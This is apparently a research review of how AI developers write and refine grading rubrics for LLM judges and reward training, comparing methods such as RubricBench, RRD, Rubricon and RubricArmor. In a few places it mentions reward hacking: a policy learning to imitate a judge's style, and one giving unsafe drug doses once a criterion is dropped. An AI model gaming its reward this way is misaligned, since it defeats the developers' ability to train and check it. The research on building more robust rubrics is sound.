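Self-preference may do less damage in training than in rankings. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so a judge that gives every answer from the policy the same four-point bonus doesn't change the update. The bonus does harm if it varies. For example, if answers that sound more like the judge get a larger bonus, the policy would learn to imitate the judge's style. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not test this in training.

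Models trained on another model's output can also inherit its mistakes. To guard against this, Anugraha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's scores with the correct scores in the original datasets and discarded about 6,000 of 20,000 examples because the two disagreed. This check works only where someone already knows the correct score, and it can't catch a bad rubric that happens to lead to a correct score.

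### Does the model have to be closed?

Most of these problems come from closed access, but developers originally chose closed models for their ability. The best open-weight models probably trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. If writing and applying criteria doesn't require the very latest level of ability, developers could use a strong open-weight model instead.

Loye and colleagues made a direct comparison for writing. They took 200 of their training tasks and had GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B each write a rubric for every task. People then revised GPT-5.1's rubrics, correcting criteria that were vague, too permissive or illogical, and the revised version served as the reference. For each task, the researchers scored the same eight attempts with every rubric and averaged the results. They measured how far each model's average was from the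 reference, on a scale from about −1 to 1:

| Rubric generator | Benign tasks | Sensitive tasks | Harmful tasks | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.110 | 0.247 | 0.094 | 0.136 |

Lower numbers mean closer agreement. GPT-5.1 agreed most closely with the reference overall, and the researchers cite this as a reason to use it. But the test favored GPT-5.1, because the reference was an edited copy of its rubrics. Any criterion the editors left unchanged counted as perfect agreement for GPT-5.1, while an equally good criterion from another model could count as a difference.

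The researchers also had GPT-5.1 write the rubrics five times, and the scores from two versions differed by 0.120 on average. This is more than the 0.115 between GPT-5.1's original rubrics and the edited ones, and far more than the 0.021 between GPT-5.1 and Qwen in the table. A new set of GPT-5.1 rubrics might therefore have been no closer to the reference than Qwen's. Qwen did do worse on sensitive and harmful tasks, which matters for safety training, but the comparison gives little reason to think a closed model is necessary. However, it covers only one kind of rubric, written to a detailed template, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the Qwen rubrics to see whether the differences mattered.

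An open-weight model can be the better choice for judging. Rezaei and colleagues got higher scores from GRPO when they replaced GPT-4o mini with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. GPT-4o mini is a small and fairly old closed model, so this result doesn't show that open-weight judges beat the best closed ones.

A large open-weight model is free to download but expensive to run, since it needs several data-center chips. Smaller judges may help. Xie and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, which fits on one ordinary graphics card, and compared three ways of getting a verdict from it. They had the model write the verdict, compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The probe agreed best with the labelled verdicts.

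When the probe supplied the reward in GRPO, a policy's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. The probe judges quickly once trained, but it has to learn from labelled verdicts that a person or a stronger model still has to supply.

A developer can now use open-weight models for the whole process. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the rubric generator and the judge are both versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They were trained to learn from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger open-weight model, with about 30,000 examples for the generator and 61,000 for the judge. Anyone can keep copies of these models, run them on private data and repeat the experiment.

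Using an open-weight generator removes the dependence on a closed service, but perhaps not all of the influence of closed models. If Anthropic's account of DeepSeek is correct, some of the grading ability of DeepSeek's models may have come from Claude. Open-weight generators can also share the weaknesses of closed ones. In the comparison by Loye and colleagues, the rubrics from all three models tended to give higher scores than the human-revised version, because the reviewers had mainly tightened criteria that were too easy to meet.

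## How far do rubrics written from the prompt alone fall short?

A rubric is useful only if it helps a judge pick the better answer, whether the model that generated it is closed or open-weight. The simplest way to get a rubric is to show a model only the prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics in *RubricBench*, a benchmark released that March.

RubricBench consists of 1,147 preference pairs from older datasets, covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. The judge picks one answer from each pair, and its accuracy is how often it picks the one people preferred. Random guessing would get about 50%.

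Zhang and colleagues wanted hard pairs, so they kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions. The first was that the prompt combined several requirements, some of them unstated. The second was that the rejected answer looked better than the preferred one because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. The third was that judge models made at least two separate reasoning errors when they compared the answers.

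Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students, wrote the human rubrics. For each prompt, two people independently listed yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only criteria with consensus. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria, some of which cover requirements the prompt doesn't state. For example, a good walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the user mentions neither.

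### The size of the gap

Each model judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The rest of the set-up stayed the same. These are three of the seven models, with accuracy as of March 2026:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Rubric gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
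| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |

The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven models. It wasn't much smaller for better models than for the older GPT-4o-mini, which had a gap of 26.7 points. Writing a rubric raised the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro by only about three points over having none. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than guessing, which is possible because the worse answer so often looks better.

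The gap varied a lot by type of task. With Gemini-3-Flash as judge, it was 11 points for instruction following, 19 for science and mathematics, 28 for chat, 29 for coding and 66 for safety. The small gap for instruction following makes sense because those prompts state most of their requirements, which the generator can largely copy. On safety, the model's own rubrics led to the right choice only 25% of the time, probably because they often left out the requirement to refuse. But safety pairs are only 7% of the benchmark, and without them the overall gap for this model would still be about 24 points.

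Zhang and colleagues also tried using more computation to improve the models' rubrics. Sampling 32 rubrics instead of four lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57% however many it sampled. Having the models revise their rubrics didn't help either. Over two rounds of revision, Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% and back to 58.2%. By contrast, two human criteria picked at random raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%.

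### How many human criteria do the models find?

To see what the generated rubrics were missing, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the human ones using two measures:

recall = human criteria matched by at least one generated criterion ÷ all human criteria

hallucination rate = generated criteria that match no human criterion ÷ all generated criteria

They tested five published ways of generating rubrics. Recall was between 26% and 54%, and the hallucination rate was between 54% and 76%. OpenRubric wrote about 15 criteria per prompt but found fewer than half of the human ones. RocketEval wrote only about four, which gave it the lowest hallucination rate but a recall of just 35%. CheckEval had the highest recall, but it had some human help because it starts from broad criteria that people have chosen.

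The hallucination rate sounds worse than it is, because two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. In the warfarin example, "mentions side effects" would be too broad to match "states the bleeding risk". "Asks about his other medicines" would match nothing in that rubric and would count as a hallucination, although a pharmacist might well want it. A model did the matching, and on a sample of 200 generated criteria it agreed with people 79% of the time.

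Another result from the same paper suggests that most of the unmatched criteria are relevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each criterion from 1 to 5 by how necessary it was to the user's request. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The 17.9% is far below any of the hallucination rates. The generated criteria were more often extremely rigid than the human ones, for instance by requiring exact wording or formatting.

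Like the Hyperscribe clinicians, business experts don't fully agree with each other. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (July 2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two experts' rubrics differed by 3.6 on average. On one case, the experts' scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%. The experts also broadly accepted the machine-written rubrics, but the benchmark had reference solutions derived from instructors' material, so the rubric generator may have had access to more than the prompt.

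Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the two annotators' lists match before the reviewer merges them, which would be the obvious baseline for RubricBench. If the annotators matched each other on only 60% of criteria, for example, a recall of 54% would look quite good.

A generated rubric can also become more useful even as a larger share of its criteria match nothing in the human rubric. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, had successive versions of a Qwen model write rubrics from the prompt alone and kept the judge fixed. Moving from Qwen3.7-flash to Qwen3.8-flash raised the share of unmatched criteria from 59% to 71%, but it also raised recall (the share of human criteria covered) from 40% to 53% and the judge's accuracy from 47% to 55%. This suggests that missing an important criterion does more harm than including some unnecessary ones.

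### When the generator accepts a bad premise

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a generated rubric that reverses the verdict. A user asks for Java code that converts any SQL database query to the format used by MongoDB, which isn't realistic because the two systems work too differently. One answer offers a partial converter and claims it handles everything. The other explains that full coverage isn't feasible and proposes code for a limited set of queries.

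The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge the problem, state which queries it supports and implement those. The generated rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement and also requires a particular library and programming pattern, neither of which the user asked for. This reverses the human rubric's ranking, so an answer that falsely claims to be complete ranks above the honest one.

The case may be less clear-cut, though. Zhang and colleagues reuse the prompt to illustrate a judge misapplying a human rubric. In that example, one answer contains code that doesn't compile, and the other is a skeleton that compiles but has only comments where the conversion code should be. They fault the judge for choosing the skeleton. If these are the same two answers, the honest one contained almost no working code, and a user might reasonably have wanted neither.

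The generated rubrics in the paper's other examples have a similar problem. In one, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate rather than guess, while the generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% wins. In another, a user requests a graphic, fetishistic description of a real singer's body. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the generated one requires the details.

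In all three cases, the generator turned the request into a list of specifications without checking whether the request made sense. To write the right criterion, it would have had to notice the problem with the request, which is much of what a good answer requires. A rubric stating that "all cases" is impossible therefore gives the judge most of the solution.

### Is rubric writing really the bottleneck?

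Zhang and colleagues conclude that today's models can judge well enough and that the main obstacle is writing the criteria. Their best evidence is a small study in which two people judged 100 of the pairs. The people chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini, judging the same pairs, scored 83% and 54%. A better judge therefore couldn't make up for the flaws in the generated rubrics, at least when it had to follow them.

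Judges also make mistakes, and their accuracy with human rubrics stops at about 85%. In one coding example, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge marked one answer as lacking it, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. In another example, the rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge counted all criteria equally and picked the answer that met four out of five, even though it missed an essential one. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating essential criteria from optional ones or adding weights, which might fix both mistakes.

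They also count a third example as the judge's error, but the human rubric seems more at fault. Both answers to a question about drinking water met every criterion, so the judge had to invent a reason to prefer one.

These errors don't help explain the rubric gap. In the 100-pair study, replacing Gemini's rubric with the human one added 31 points when people judged and 29 when Gemini did, so perfect judging might make the gap slightly larger. The problem with the hallucination rate doesn't shrink the gap either, because accuracy depends only on which answer the judge picks, not on whether the criteria match.

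The way the pairs were chosen matters more, because the researchers selected some of them for being pairs that judge models reasoned badly about. Models were therefore likely to do badly on them again, including when writing rubrics. The researchers didn't also select pairs that people found difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on more ordinary pairs. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% on three general benchmarks without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. These benchmarks have no human rubrics, but such rubrics could raise the 78.5% by at most 21.5 points.

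That result is also a reason to be cautious about using generated rubrics by default. On ordinary pairs, the model already judged well from its overall impression, and having it write criteria first made its judgments 8.5 points worse.

The people who wrote the human rubrics and the people who labeled the answers may also have similar tastes, such as preferring a frank "this can't be done" to a confident attempt. Some users would probably prefer a savings estimate with a clearly stated 3% assumption to a question about the rate, but the human rubric would mark that estimate down. The rubric writers can't simply have copied the labels, though, because they didn't see the answers and the labels came from older datasets.

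Sun and colleagues got GPT-OSS-120B to 82.8% on RubricBench with criteria learned from preference labels, almost the same as the 83.1% it got with human rubrics. The labels came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs, although the researchers removed overlapping examples. So part of what a human rubric adds may be knowledge of what labellers tend to like. If so, the gap between generated and human rubrics overstates how much worse the generated ones are at identifying quality. It still correctly measures how much worse they are at predicting people's choices, which is what many developers mostly care about.

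Human rubrics can also be wrong. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a short, polite email, but the human rubric emphasized completeness, so the judge chose a long reply that covered topics the user hadn't asked for.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Several groups have since run newer models on RubricBench. In the June 2026 runs, each judge wrote its own rubrics, while in the November runs a Qwen model wrote them and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash judged. A dash means the researchers didn't report a result with human rubrics.

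| Run | Judge | No rubric | Prompt-only rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, March 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Sun and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% | 83.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 60.3% | – |
| Sun and colleagues, June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 64.4% | – |
| Sun and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 63.7% | 57.6% | – |
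| Deng and colleagues, November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash (rubrics by Qwen3.7-flash) | 47.0% | 47.1% | 75.1% |
| Deng and colleagues, November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash (rubrics by Qwen3.8-flash) | 47.0% | 54.9% | 75.1% |

The gap remains, though it may be narrowing. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 28 points in March and 24 in June, but the model was the same, so the difference comes from the set-up and not from progress. If GPT-5.4 were about as accurate as the other judges when using human rubrics, its gap would be in the low to mid-20s. Deng and colleagues provide the clearest sign of improvement, because they changed only the generator, and the gap fell from 28 points to 20 with the newer Qwen model. They used only 230 pairs, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

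Whether a prompt-only rubric beats no rubric seems to depend on the model. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by eight points and lowered Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's by six. Results without a rubric also vary between studies. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% in March and 56.1% in Sun and colleagues' run. Small gains from a generated rubric are therefore weak evidence that it helps, but human-written rubrics added at least 20 points in every run that measured their effect.

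None of these runs used a leading closed model from the second half of 2026 to write the rubrics. *Rubricon* reported 59.8% in October with GPT-5.1, which was also given sample answers, but that result isn't comparable because it excludes pairs whose scores were within 0.10 of each other.

Rubrics written from the prompt alone also fall short outside RubricBench. In October 2026, *RubricArmor* found that rubrics generated by direct prompting did little better than guessing on the reasoning part of JudgeBench, another benchmark for judges. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, tested more recent models on a different kind of task and found that the generated rubrics failed because they were too strict.

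Asgari and colleagues invented 12 cloud computing systems with known security flaws. They prepared 72 reports on these systems, of which 24 were correct and 48 each contained one deliberate error. The researchers wrote six criteria for each system. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 12 for each from an inventory of the system, without seeing any reports. A report passed only if it met every criterion.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, every flawed report was rejected under both kinds of rubric. The judge accepted 96% of the correct reports when it used the researchers' criteria, but 4% when it used the generated ones. Using a different Claude model as judge changed these results by only a few points. Nearly all of the generated criteria that correct reports failed required something the task didn't, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access.

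The researchers had an advantage because they planted the flaws and wrote their criteria with those flaws in mind. The pass rule also made the difference look extreme. When they let reports fail one criterion, a similar generated rubric passed 69% of correct reports instead of 6%. Under a weighted score, a criterion that every report fails wouldn't change the ranking.

However, generated criteria were also too strict on answers that other people had labelled. On RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked claims that the source text didn't support, Sonnet passed 81% of the faithful answers without a rubric and 41% with ten generated criteria. Several of these criteria forbade any inference beyond the source, while the annotators had accepted modest inferences.

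Having a model check the rubric for gaps and ambiguities made it worse. After Opus revised the researchers' own criteria for the security reports, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, mainly because Opus had added requirements.

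## Can a fixed model improve its own rubrics by comparing answers?

Claude Opus 5.5 revised the security criteria only by rereading them. Several groups have had better results by having the model test its criteria on sample answers. The model drafts a rubric, a judge applies it to the answers, and the model revises the rubric based on the results. The answers don't need to be labeled, and most of these methods don't train a model.

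There is good evidence that reading a rubric is a poor way to tell whether it works. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked other models which version was better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the better HealthBench rubric 40% of the time when it read the two rubrics, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each one.

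### What pass rates show

Suppose a stronger model writes five answers to the warfarin question and a weaker model writes three. A judge might give these invented results:

| Criterion | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference in pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions ibuprofen | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| States the bleeding risk | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | +0.33 |
| Names a usual alternative with its limits | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | +0.60 |
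| Asks for his latest clotting test | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Is one sentence long | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | −0.67 |

The first and fourth criteria can't rank these eight answers because every answer gets the same verdict. The other three separate the answers, but the last one favors the weaker model, which suggests that it rewards the wrong thing. *Rubricon* calls the difference in the last column the strong–weak edge.

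A criterion that every answer fails can still be worth keeping. Better models will probably keep mentioning ibuprofen, so the ibuprofen criterion will never be much use, but some of them might start asking about the clotting test. When Rubricon looks for spare criteria to add, it therefore discards those that every sample passes and keeps those that every sample fails. The risk is that every sample fails because the criterion is unreasonable, as with many of the generated criteria in the security reports.

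Sample answers also help before anyone computes a pass rate, because they show the generator what real answers contain. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (February 2026), Shen, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics and then judge 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone. When the generator also saw eight sample answers, accuracy rose to 66.8%. With the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B, accuracy was 57.4% without a rubric, 41.5% with prompt-only rubrics and 56.0% with rubrics written from samples, so the samples recovered most of the lost accuracy but gave no gain over judging without a rubric.

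### Making criteria harder

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, used sample answers to build a set of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, in three steps:

1. **Draft.** A model writes criteria from the prompt, a sample answer and a list of general principles, for example that criteria should be clear and possible to check.
2. **Combine.** Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each write a draft. A model then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts, so that one model's blind spots matter less.
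3. **Harden.** A model looks at two of the highest-scoring answers, works out what makes an excellent answer exceptional, and adds criteria for it. "Is the code correct?" might gain a companion about handling edge cases efficiently.

The third step is meant to stop scores from bunching near the maximum. It seems to work, since Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, averaged only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics.

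The most informative test kept the questions fixed. Li and colleagues took the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues and trained Qwen3-14B-Base once with the original rubrics and once with new ones from their own pipeline. The HealthBench score rose from 47.7 with the original rubrics to 62.1 with the new ones. The new rubrics also came from newer models, so the three steps may not account for all of this large gain.

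Li and colleagues' headline result is weaker evidence. After two stages of training, the same small model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2. But they trained their model specifically for medicine and took GPT-5's score from published figures rather than testing GPT-5 themselves.

### Splitting broad criteria

Shen and colleagues show the generator sample answers and also use them to find criteria that are too broad. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), treats a criterion as too broad if many good answers meet it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers, and the generator splits any criterion that more than two of the eight meet. For example, it might split "discusses drug safety" into "states the bleeding risk" and "warns that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen".

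Two filters then remove bad criteria. One discards any criterion that favors answers by Llama3-8B, a weak model, over answers by GPT-4o. The other uses a model to remove criteria that largely repeat existing ones. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The reason for removing repetition comes from a bound on the probability that the rubric picks the worse answer:

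P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² ÷ wᵀΣw)

Here w is the list of weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better answer, and Σ describes how much the criteria's errors vary together. In the simplest case, all criteria are equally informative and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. Then m criteria count as m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, for example, twenty criteria count as fewer than two. RRD therefore also gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to move together, and it can estimate how much they do so without labels. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

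The bound assumes that every criterion points toward the better answer at least slightly. Nobody can check this without labels, so RRD relies on the stronger model's answers usually being better.

GPT-4o scored 73.3%, 17.7 points higher than without a rubric, but most of this gain depended on sample answers from Gemini. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, the same method reached only 62.3%, compared with 72.4% when Gemini wrote them all. Many JudgeBench questions have a right answer, so Gemini's samples may simply have given GPT-4o the solution. In a later test by Yang, Pan and colleagues with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the generator, RRD with equal weights averaged 71.6% over nine test sets, barely above the 71.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone.

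RRD did help in training, though. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 ordinary chat prompts, with GPT-4o writing the rubrics and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B judging. RRD raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, from 77.9% to 82.8%, while rubrics written from sample answers without any splitting raised it to 79.2%.

### Sampling, adding and pruning

Rubricon reuses RRD's comparison of strong and weak models and puts more effort into finding missing criteria. In its main tests, GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics and five sample answers per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B wrote three weaker answers, and GPT-5 mini judged.

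The generator first writes five complete drafts, and Rubricon keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average edge. It then adds criteria in four ways:

- It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- It breaks the prompt into separate requirements and covers any that the rubric misses.
- It has the model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might overlook. A reviewer who sees only the task and the answer (in fact another model call) lists the defects, and the model turns these into criteria.
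- It has the model write an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer lists what a good answer would still need.

Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a model judges an evasive or weak answer could meet. It can then repeat the adding and pruning.

To test the result, the researchers had eight other models answer each prompt, then ranked the answers once with the generated rubric and once with the expert one. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau. Over four benchmarks, Rubricon averaged 0.428, and RRD, the best alternative, averaged 0.393. The advertised 9% is the relative gain, and the absolute gain is 0.035. This is a real improvement, but the agreement with experts is still modest. The clinicians in the Hyperscribe study agreed with each other at 0.47 to 0.57 before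 scores bunched, measured with Kendall's tau, which usually gives lower numbers than Spearman's correlation. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough.

The other advertised figure, a 4.5% gain on HealthBench, is also relative. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.0315 higher (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.043) when trained with Rubricon's rubrics than with RRD's, which implies scores of roughly 0.73 and 0.70. The Rubricon-trained model still scored higher when GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 5 judged the final answers instead of the judge used in training.

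Rubricon needs no human labels, but its generator received expert material on two of the four benchmarks. This material was experts' step-by-step reasoning for the law and finance tasks and expert-written answers for HealthBench. RRD received the same material, so the comparison is fair, but part of Rubricon's agreement with experts may come from this material.

The researchers work for Handshake AI, which sells expert data to AI developers. They recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. That advice suits the company's business, but it is also reasonable given the correlation of 0.428.

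### Separating answers isn't enough

Rubricon's own results cast doubt on choosing criteria by how well they separate answers. Picking the draft with the highest average edge raised the correlation by only 0.005, from 0.359 to 0.364. Writing bad answers and looking for their defects then added another 0.026.

One problem is that the edge measures which model wrote an answer, and the stronger model's answers differ from the weaker model's in many ways that don't matter. If the stronger model uses more headings, "uses headings" gets a positive edge and survives the filter. Shen and colleagues also warn that repeated splitting can produce criteria that follow stylistic quirks of the samples. In an example from Rubrics on Trial, one answer correctly names Canberra but fails two style criteria, while a wrong answer meets both. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins two criteria to one.

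The filter can also remove good criteria. Shen and colleagues note that people sometimes prefer caution, brevity or a refusal even when the stronger model doesn't provide it. They recommend turning off the filter for such topics or checking criteria against several strong models.

A criterion can also matter when it doesn't separate the answers. Suppose none of the eight answers to the warfarin question gives an ibuprofen dose without a warning. All eight then pass the criterion against doing so, but if a developer drops it, a policy in training can start giving such doses without losing any reward. Because a pass rate on today's answers is weak evidence of what a policy might learn to do later, some methods revise rubrics during training.

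### Writing answers to test a criterion

To check whether a criterion is needed, Rubrics on Trial writes answers that differ only on that criterion. It starts with an empty rubric. In each round, a model proposes a new criterion or splits an old one, and the criterion must pass two comparisons.

Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is "checks the options in at least two separate steps". In the first comparison, the model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. The edit removes the explanation, leaving only "Answer: (C)". The full answer is better, so the criterion passes.

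In the second comparison, the model starts instead with the best answer it can write that breaks the criterion, such as the one-sentence answer that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. It then edits this answer to meet the criterion by using two steps. The edit doesn't improve the answer, so the method rejects the criterion as unnecessary. A criterion enters the rubric only if meeting it makes the answer better in both comparisons.

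Yang, Pan and colleagues also show why comparing such answers could predict the result of training. If training made the policy meet the whole rubric and otherwise changed it as little as possible, the trained policy would write the same answers that the original policy writes when it happens to meet the rubric. It would then be possible to find out which rubric is better without training a policy. Real training never meets these conditions exactly, and the method judges each criterion from a few edited answers, so the argument motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that its predictions are right.

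Tests of the method used nine sets of preference pairs from three benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applying them. Average accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone. The best alternative, Chasing the Tail, an earlier method that refines criteria by contrasting strong answers, reached 76.0%. Without the second comparison, which tests whether a criterion is necessary, the new method's accuracy fell to 76.1%, removing nearly all of its lead over Chasing the Tail.

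*Rubric Armor*, by the same lead author with Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), takes the opposite approach and looks for missing criteria. A model attacks the current rubric by writing a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if a rubric for a question about France's capital only checks for "Paris", an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model call must confirm that the defect exists and seriously lowers quality. A third call revises the rubric, and the revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still intact. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

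With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as generator and GPT-4.1-mini as judge, *RubricArmor* raised average accuracy on the same nine sets from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for Chasing the Tail. The gain came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out bad answers. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, slightly above the first draft. This fits the earlier finding that models are bad at criticizing a rubric they have only read.

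The average gains make both methods look more useful for open-ended questions than they probably are. On the reasoning part of JudgeBench, Rubrics on Trial raised accuracy from 62% to 90%, but these questions have right answers, and the rubric can contain them, as in the example about primes, where the existing criterion is "Select (C) 29". Writing and comparing many answers gives the model more attempts at solving the problem, which may explain much of the gain. On the chat pairs of RM-Bench, Rubrics on Trial gained 5 points and RubricArmor gained 4.

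Both methods also rely on a model to decide which answer is better or whether a defect is serious. In RubricArmor, the same model writes the rubric, attacks it and confirms the attack, so it may miss the same defect each time. Yang, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons may be wrong on complex code, and the gain on JudgeBench's coding questions was only 1.4 points.

### New criteria for every pair

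A generator can write a new rubric for each pair of answers instead of perfecting one rubric per prompt. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the generator first lists the main differences between two answers and then writes weighted criteria about them. The judge scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program computes the weighted average. The generator isn't shown which answer people preferred, unlike in methods that learn criteria from labelled pairs.

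Both answers in the first warfarin table stated the bleeding risk, so this rubric would leave that criterion out. The remaining three criteria are referral (weight 5), an alternative (weight 4) and not giving a dose without a warning (weight 8). If Answer A is much better (+2) on referral and dosing but much worse (−2) on the alternative, its score is (5×2 − 4×2 + 8×2) ÷ 17, or about 1.1, so it wins.

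On RewardBench 2, another set of answers with known preferences, the open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 90.7% when it listed the differences between both answers before writing the criteria, and then judged the answers itself. It scored 88.9% when it saw both answers but didn't list their differences first, and 86.2% when it wrote the criteria from the question alone. The best conventional reward model in the comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1%.

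This method still needs some human input and training. A general guideline tells the generator what kinds of criteria to write and which faults are unacceptable. Experts wrote the first version, and Jia and colleagues then trained a separate model to improve it, using about 2,000 preference pairs labelled by people. With the experts' original guideline, the score was only 85.4%, so improving the guideline mattered at least as much as looking at the differences between answers. Writing one guideline and labelling a modest number of pairs is still much less work for people than writing thousands of rubrics.

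The method also worked better than a conventional reward model in training. Jia and colleagues trained an in-house model with each, and its average over five public benchmarks was 71.3 with the new rubrics and 68.4 with the reward model. To limit the number of comparisons, they chose one answer at random from each group and compared the others with it, which takes 15 comparisons for a group of 16 instead of 120.

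The drawback is that nobody can write these rubrics in advance, have an expert review them or reuse them in the next training pass, so the generator has to run as often as the judge. Jia and colleagues consider closed models impractical for this because of their cost and rate limits, and they tested only open-weight judges.

### Does the generator have to be closed?

RubricHub and Rubricon used closed models to write the rubrics in their main experiments. RubricHub's training needed no closed judge, since GPT-OSS-120B applied the rubrics. For three of the other methods, researchers tried several generators on JudgeBench. These are the results, all from 2026:

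| Method | Generator | Open-weight? | Prompt-only rubric | Refined rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRD | Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | 41.5% | 64.8% |
| RRD | GPT-4o | No | 42.9% | 73.3% |
| Rubrics on Trial | GLM-5.1 | Yes | 78.7% | 86.2% |
| Rubrics on Trial | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Yes | 71.2% | 81.5% |
| Rubrics on Trial | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | No | 65.1% | 76.0% |
| Rubrics on Trial | GPT-4.1 | No | 60.9% | 64.0% |
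| RubricArmor | GLM-5.1 | Yes | 85.4% | 86.3% |
| RubricArmor | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| RubricArmor | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Yes | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| RubricArmor | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | No | 62.1% | 73.6% |
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1 | No | 61.5% | 64.8% |

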